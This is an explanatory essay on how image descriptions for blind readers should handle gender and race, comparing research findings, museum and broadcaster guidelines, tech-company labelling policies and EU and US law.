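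Naming the person, as in "Robin Ellis speaks under a banner", avoids both "woman" and "dark brown skin". Readers who know Ellis can remember what she looks like, and others can look her up. But a stranger learns little from a name about what is in the picture, and even friends may want to know that she has changed her hair. For famous people, Bennett and colleagues recommend giving both the name and a description, so that blind readers can find out who gets represented in the media.

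Names also give clues about gender and ethnicity. "Robin" could be a woman or a man, but many readers will assume that "Leila" is a woman. The Leila in Bennett's example is non-binary.

The union knows its speakers' names, but a platform usually doesn't know the names of the people in its images. Face recognition could supply them. The software converts a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists stored for known people, and outputs a name if it finds a close enough match. According to Hanley and colleagues, blind participants in Facebook's research requested face recognition more than most other features. Facebook held back at first because of other users' privacy, but by early 2021 it was naming people who had opted in.

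Hanley and colleagues consider taking this further. Once the software knew who was in the picture, it could copy their gender and other details from their profile instead of guessing. This would solve much of the accuracy problem, but someone who doesn't want software to guess their gender could prevent it by letting the company recognise their face, which they may not want either. Blind users might also feel that they were forcing this choice on their friends.

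An opt-in rule doesn't completely protect people who refuse. The software has to measure a face to find out whether that person has opted in, so it also analyses people who never agreed. The company can reduce the danger by deleting those measurements immediately, but that doesn't give people the choice over being analysed that nearly all of Bennett's participants wanted. If the only aim is to avoid writing "woman", face recognition is an intrusive way to do it. It makes more sense for blind people sorting through their own family photos, because they can ask their relatives for permission.

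### Leaving the word out, or hedging it

Software that can't ask anyone could at least leave gender out when the picture doesn't make it clear. *BioPro* (2025) presents a method for getting vision-language models to do this. It uses 5,000 pairs of pictures, each with one male and one female version, to identify the part of a model's internal representation that varies with gender, so the method can remove it. The paper evaluates captions on photographs in which annotators had marked the person's gender as clear (10,780 photographs) or unclear (3,410), for example because the person was facing away.

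The researchers wanted the model to use as few gendered words as possible for the unclear pictures, and about as many as before for the clear ones. This would stop a model from calling every firefighter a man when the face isn't visible. But they measured only whether a caption contained a gendered word, not whether the word matched the person's own account.

A description can instead keep the word but mark it as an impression. "A speaker who appears to be a woman" explicitly describes perceived gender, which is all a photograph can establish. The phrase can be true even if the speaker is a man, and it gives blind readers roughly the same information that sighted visitors get from the image. Some participants in the cartoon project recommended this wording.

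The man may still object, because the caption describes him to every reader as looking like a woman. Like "a person", a hedge is revealing if it is used for only some people, so the editor should use the same wording for everyone whose gender the editor infers only from a photograph.

Hedges are useful only if readers notice them. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) studied how six blind and visually impaired people responded to captions that didn't fit the rest of a post. The participants trusted the captions a great deal and made up details to explain the mismatch. For example, a reader who finds "a woman" under a man's post about himself might suppose that his sister is in the picture too.

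MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 people to test the effect of phrasing. Participants were more likely to doubt the caption when its wording stressed the chance of error than when it stressed the chance of being right. Readers respond differently to "20% likely to be wrong" and "80% likely to be right," even though the estimate is the same. The captions came from much weaker software than today's, but people probably still tend to trust a fluent sentence.

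Blind people disagree about whether they want warnings about uncertainty. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* proposed words like "Less certain" or "Possible", while another doubted that software could measure its own accuracy without knowing the truth. That doubt applies especially to gender, since a model's confidence concerns only how someone looks. "Appears to be" avoids this problem because it makes clear that the judgement is based on appearance and doesn't give a probability.

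### Nine descriptions of the same picture

Another way to reveal uncertainty is to show readers where descriptions disagree. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that has three vision-language models describe a picture three times each, then summarises where the nine descriptions agree and differ. For example, it might report that one model described a chair as red and another as pink.

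Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried the tool. With it, they identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description, and they rated the descriptions as less reliable. Fourteen preferred having the variations. The sample is small and the participants already used AI descriptions regularly, but the effect is large. The tool also works with commercial models that don't provide confidence estimates.

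For the union's photograph, such a tool might report that six descriptions mention a woman and three mention a person. That would warn readers that "woman" is a choice of word. But if all nine descriptions wrongly called a man "a woman", their agreement would make the mistake look reliable.

### Letting readers decide how much they hear

Finally, the union could divide the description into layers.

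| When readers hear it | Text |
|---|---|
| Straight away | Robin Ellis speaks under a banner reading "Equal pay now". |
| If they ask about appearance | Short grey hair, dark brown skin, a suit. |
| If they ask about identity | Ellis describes herself as a Black woman. |

Mentioning race and gender only in an optional longer description addresses the complaint that a caption forces every reader to think about them, and it suits readers who want different things. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) tested short descriptions that 12 blind and low-vision users could choose to extend. *Say It My Way* (2026) concludes from work with blind users that people should be able to choose not only the length of a description but also which kinds of detail appear at each level. It also notes that preferences may depend on whether someone has ever been able to see.

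Describing an image in layers may also make readers more careful. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites an earlier system, ImageExplorer, that let blind people explore a picture by touch, one layer at a time. Its users became more sceptical of incorrect AI descriptions than people who read a finished caption.

Designers still have to decide what each setting covers. *ViDscribe* (2026), a system that describes online videos, lets viewers choose between objective and interpretive descriptions and turn mentions of colour on or off. The objective setting tells the model to describe only what is observable, but a model could easily treat "woman" as observable. The instruction for turning colour off applies to every visual element, so a model that follows it literally will omit "grey hair" and "dark brown skin" and may use "woman" or "Black" instead to tell people apart.

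Giving readers control also does little for the person pictured. If Ellis hasn't supplied the words for the third layer, the describer has still guessed her race and gender, and readers can see the guess with one more click. Anyone can open that layer, so it wouldn't keep Asher's secret from his adviser.

The first layer matters most because many readers will never open the others. The speaker's gender may be part of the point when she is under a banner about equal pay, so the union should move Ellis's own description to the first layer if she agrees. The line about the nine white men belongs in the ordinary text of the page, where readers can find it without opening a layer.

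## What rules do museums, platforms and AI companies follow?

The union's editor can draw on rules for describing people that museums, broadcasters, archives and technology companies have already written. But the rules conflict, mostly because some of their writers worried more about guessing wrong and others about leaving information out.

### Two museums, "and" and "or"

Cooper Hewitt's *Guidelines for Image Description* start from the principle that people who can see something should share it with those who can't. But the museum tells staff not to assume gender, and to describe it where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". The Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) in Chicago is stricter. According to Hanley and colleagues, its staff use "person" by default and may mention gender only when it is "clearly evident and verifiable" and readers need it to understand the picture.

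If "performed" and "evident" both mean that most viewers would agree, the two rules can give different results for the union's photograph, depending on the speaker.

| Who the speaker is | Cooper Hewitt | MCA Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Ellis, whom most visitors take for a woman and who has told the union she is one | "woman" | "woman" |
| A stranger whom most visitors take for a woman and whom nobody can ask | "woman" | "person" |
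| A man whom most visitors take for a woman but who has told the union he is a man | "man" | "person" |

The Chicago rule prevents guesses about the stranger, but blind readers miss an impression that most sighted visitors get. It also leaves out a word the man might have liked to see in the caption. But it would protect the privacy of Asher, the trans student whose adviser takes him for a woman, because nobody could call him "a man" when that isn't evident from his photograph. Under Cooper Hewitt's rule, read literally, staff who knew his gender should publish it.

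Cooper Hewitt's examples show how hard it is to tell when gender is "clearly performed". One is a 1967 drawing of a man at the wheel of a convertible, turning towards a woman in a red bikini. The museum uses "man" and "woman" because gender is clearly performed and important to the content. Another shows two visitors playing with an installation, one in a halter top and the other with long hair. The museum calls them "people" because it doesn't know how they identify.

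A better explanation for the difference than the clothes is that the couple in the car are fictional, so the describer can't misgender anyone. A halter top suggests a woman nearly as strongly as a bikini does. But the guidelines don't limit "performed" to fictional people. In a third example, a saxophonist in a pinstripe suit and tie has the alt text "A man plays a tenor saxophone", with no explanation of how the museum knew the saxophonist's gender.

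### Skin tone first, or no skin tone at all

Both museums prefer describing skin tone to naming race or ethnicity. Sina Bahram, who advised both, told an interviewer that describers can see skin colour but have to infer ethnicity. This addresses the objection that a photograph doesn't show anyone's ancestry. Cooper Hewitt recommends using the five emoji skin tones and allows words such as "Asian" only where staff have verified the person's ethnicity.

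The museum makes an exception for "black and white", which staff may use wherever skin tone is obvious. It may mean these words as colours, but someone listening to a screen reader will probably hear them as races, so the exception lets a describer assign a race without checking anything. Chicago's guidelines, whose section on race is labelled a work in progress, allow describers to state race only when it is "obvious and known".

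The short alt text, which everyone hears, mentions the saxophonist's gender. His skin tone appears only in the long description, which visitors have to choose to hear. The alt text is supposed to contain the picture's most important content, though neither detail has much to do with playing the saxophone. A blind visitor who never opens the long descriptions will hear about gender much more often than skin tone.

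Under Getty's *Alt Text* guidance, describers leave out both skin tone and race unless the surrounding text gives them a compelling reason to include them. This keeps race from becoming the main thing readers notice about everyone. But if describers see a compelling reason only when the person isn't white, the captions will never identify anyone as white.

Staff at DigitalNC, a digital archive in North Carolina, include race in image descriptions when the context makes them highly certain of it, and this rule specifically covers the term "white". Archives often have evidence beyond a person's appearance, such as a newspaper report or the name of a segregated school, so their staff can be certain more often than someone captioning a stranger's holiday photograph.

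Some guides vary the wording depending on what the describer knows. The American Anthropological Association's *Guidelines to Create Image Descriptions* say that people should ideally identify their own features, and give the example "Nell, a white woman with short black hair". If the describer doesn't know how Nell identifies, the guidelines offer a version that mentions her light skin instead.

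The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* similarly recommends "person" unless the describer knows the individual, but warns that leaving out details can reinforce an idea of what a default person looks like. Its sample caption for a protest photograph describes activists "with varying disabilities, racial identities, genders". Readers learn from this that the group is mixed, but someone working only from the photograph would have to guess the activists' genders.

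### Why British theatre describers name whiteness

Audio describers have gone further than the museums in recommending identity terms. In *Describing Diversity*, Hutchinson, Thompson and Cock (2020) studied theatre description in Britain with the charity VocalEyes. They surveyed 219 people, including 71 who were blind or visually impaired, and interviewed 22. They also did the analysis of 26 audio introductions that Fryer discusses.

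In plays with only white characters, the describers never mentioned skin colour, but they told listeners about "an all-Black cast". Even in mixed casts, they nearly always indicated when a character was Black but often didn't when a character was white. They usually indicated whiteness through details such as blue eyes or ginger hair.

Hutchinson and colleagues recommend naming actors' ethnicity, gender or disability, with the actors' input where possible, and naming whiteness as well as blackness. They want describers to use what they can learn behind the scenes, but many describers, particularly in the United States, think they should say only what they see. The researchers' reason is that vague wording can erase people. One of their interviewees, an audio description user who works in theatre, complained of hearing that "somebody's got dark skin and curly hair, which doesn't mean anything",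 and the museums' preferred wording would often produce that kind of description.

If a production's whole cast is white, describers can say so in the introduction instead of repeating it for every character. Hutchinson and colleagues think that descriptions of a mixed cast should give every actor's race, not only the race of those in the minority. Under that approach, the line about nine white men on the union's page would not be enough. Each man's description should also mention that he is white if Ellis's mentions that she is Black.

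A theatre can follow this advice because the actors are in the building. VocalEyes has tried giving them a five-minute questionnaire. It became interested in consulting actors partly because of an incident on a touch tour, where blind theatregoers meet the cast and handle props. One visitor recognised an actor from the recorded description and said something like "Ah, so you are the curvy one". VocalEyes at first asked audiences not to repeat descriptions to actors, but felt uncomfortable making listeners responsible for the problem.

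Describers may change the actors' wording, because a describer's first duty is to the blind audience. Hutchinson and colleagues also decided against publishing lists of approved words, because the right word depends on the play and any list would soon go out of date.

Royal Holloway, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that their work inspired the audio description policy of the British broadcaster ITV. In 2020, ITV began to put more emphasis on visible signs of diversity, because blind audiences could not otherwise appreciate progress on screen or feel represented.

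Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, has since given similar advice. Its *Guidelines on Providing TV and On Demand Access Services* (2024) suggest that describing ethnicity or disability can tell audiences how diverse a programme is, even when these details don't affect the plot. Ofcom also advises broadcasters to consider how to avoid describing skin colour only for characters from ethnic minorities.

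That is a change from older rules such as the American Council of the Blind's, which had describers mention race only when it was "known and vital". A blind critic in Fringe of Colour's *Screen Representation Through Audio Description* argues that rules limiting mentions of race to when it matters to the plot have "systematically erased" people of colour from screen and stage. Sighted viewers can see that a doctor is Black even when, as in most films, the doctor's race makes no difference to the story.

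Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* (2023) is closer to the museums' approach. If describers can't confirm a character's racial, ethnic or gender identity and the plot hasn't established it, they must not guess. Instead, they must describe hair texture, skin colour and build for all the main characters. This rule addresses both guessing and selective mention, but it works best for fiction, because a script can establish a character's identity and news photographs have no script.

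### How Facebook cut 200 concepts to 97

Museum staff can consider one picture at a time, but Facebook had to choose rules for every photograph on its platform. Unlike the museums, it didn't publish its rules, so Hanley and colleagues reconstructed them from the company's research paper, its blog posts and 539 search results, most of which were duplicates.

To decide what its automatic alt text should mention, Facebook had 30 people look at 200,000 photographs and pick three to ten prominent concepts in each. The company took the 200 most common concepts and removed 103, leaving 97. Those removed included adjectives such as "young" and "happy" that depend on context, concepts such as "landmark" that were hard to train software to recognize, and words for personal identity such as "woman" and "man".

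The gender words were presumably among the 200 candidates because sighted people had often picked them as prominent. Facebook therefore withheld something sighted people notice, for the sake of the people pictured. But it kept "beard" and "jewelry", and a blind reader can often guess a person's gender from those words.

Facebook treated race differently from gender. Its research paper doesn't mention race, so the only sign of a policy is the representative's remark to journalists about requiring extra confidence. If the software improved until it agreed with annotators 99.9% of the time about both, "Black" could appear in a description because a confidence threshold deals only with the risk of error. "Woman" would still be blocked, which reflects the view that software shouldn't make that judgement at all.

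It is hard to see why Facebook would take that view only of gender. *Under the hood*, Facebook's 2016 announcement of the feature, says the company avoided concepts "open to interpretation". Race is open to interpretation too, as census officials knew when they kept changing its categories. But a remark to journalists is weak evidence of a considered policy, and the company may have thought less about race.

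Blind users noticed how little the descriptions contained. In a survey reported by Schiller and Farivar, 26% of respondents recommended adding more detail about the people in photographs. The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the feature "famously useless in the blind community".

Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) announced that the company's software could recognize more than 1,200 concepts, up from 100. Facebook had checked how well the software worked across genders, skin tones and ages, but didn't say whether descriptions would now mention any of these. It promised users as much information as possible, "but only correct information". This seems to be a rule about accuracy, and it doesn't make clear whether Facebook still blocked gender words.

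Later that year Facebook stopped using face recognition to name people in photographs and deleted the face templates that made it possible. This protected people who didn't want software to analyse their faces. But a blind user whose friends had all agreed to be named now heard only that a photograph might contain people.

### Gender labels for sale

Several companies sell image-labelling software to other businesses, which may use it for alt text, advertising or security. Hanley and colleagues report that in 2020 Google's Cloud Vision service replaced labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person". Google's reason was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". If true, that reason applies to every customer, including those writing alt text.

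In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its Azure face service that inferred people's gender, age, emotional state and attributes such as facial hair and make-up. It made an exception for blind users, and planned to keep using these capabilities in controlled accessibility products such as the Seeing AI app.

The exception makes sense if the main danger is what other customers might do with the labels, such as treating men and women differently without their knowledge. A blind person who hears "woman" on her own phone is much less likely to do that. But the exception doesn't help someone like Creo, whom Seeing AI misgendered in the kind of use that Microsoft wanted to protect.

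Amazon took a third approach with its Rekognition service. As of April 2021, the service sorted faces into male and female, and Amazon described the results as predictions from a face's appearance "in a particular image". A photograph can support that kind of claim about perceived gender. But if a customer's program turns "female" into the caption "a woman", readers don't see Amazon's explanation that the label is a prediction from appearance.

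### Glasses that describe a beard but not a man

Consumer Reports published a test of Meta's camera glasses by a blind reviewer, Lachi. The glasses described people's clothing, accessories, hair colour, facial hair and shoe brands. When Lachi asked about someone's gender or race, the glasses gave no answer or declined the request.

Lachi understood the likely reasons, including privacy, safety and avoiding bias, but "felt the absence of those visual identifiers", for example when looking for a friend in a crowd. One person's test doesn't establish Meta's policy, but the glasses seem to give more information about appearance than they did in 2024, when Perez couldn't get them to state the colour of a shirt.

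The behaviour resembles Facebook's old rule, which allowed "beard" but not "man", except that it covers race as well. The refusal is also much more noticeable. Someone reading Facebook's automatic alt text might not realise that the company had blocked gender words, but Lachi asked a direct question and didn't get an answer.

Be My AI, by contrast, did mention gender and ethnicity to Xie and colleagues' participants. Meta also lets wearers of its glasses call a sighted volunteer through Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI. If the glasses won't say whether a person across the room is a woman, a volunteer looking through the camera may tell the wearer. The person being described has no more say in the volunteer's answer than in the software's.

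### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act restricts classification by race more strictly than classification by gender. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list doesn't include gender, whereas Facebook had done roughly the reverse, blocking gender and applying only a threshold to race.

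The article clearly covers software built to sort faces by race, but not the union's editor, who is not an AI system. Whether the article covers a captioning model that writes "a Black woman" is less clear. Its developer could argue that the model's purpose is to describe pictures, not to categorise people, and that it never turns a face into biometric data in the legal sense. A critic could reply that the model has inferred someone's race from their face, whatever it was built for.

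The Act also exempts categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. This exemption probably wouldn't help the developer much, since a model can describe a photograph without naming anyone's race. A separate exemption covers labelling lawfully acquired collections of images, which can allow researchers to label faces to test software for bias.

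A cautious company therefore has a legal reason to prefer "dark brown skin" to "Black", whatever it thinks of appearance terms. If companies act on that reason, the ban would affect what blind Europeans hear even if no court ever applied it to image descriptions.

### Campaigns for a ban, and governments on the other side

In 2021 the digital rights group Access Now and the LGBT+ group All Out called for an EU ban on automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation. Like Keyes, they objected to software deciding who people are, however accurately it did so. The final AI Act prohibits using biometric data to infer sexual orientation but has no equivalent ban for gender.

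A complete ban on inferring gender from faces could also stop a blind person's phone from describing someone as "a woman". Lawmakers could add an exception for accessibility, as Microsoft did. They would have to decide whether it covered only private answers to a blind user or also public, searchable alt text.

The United States government has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to recognise only two sexes and treat them as unchangeable. Another order, in July 2025, required the AI models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. As an example of existing models' faults, it cited an answer that ruled out misgendering a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

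Neither order mentions image descriptions. Someone who accepts the January order's definition would say that a caption calling a trans woman "a woman" is false, while Kapusta would say that calling her "a man" misgenders her. Even with that definition, a federal web editor who had only a photograph of a speaker with short grey hair and a suit would have to guess the speaker's sex.
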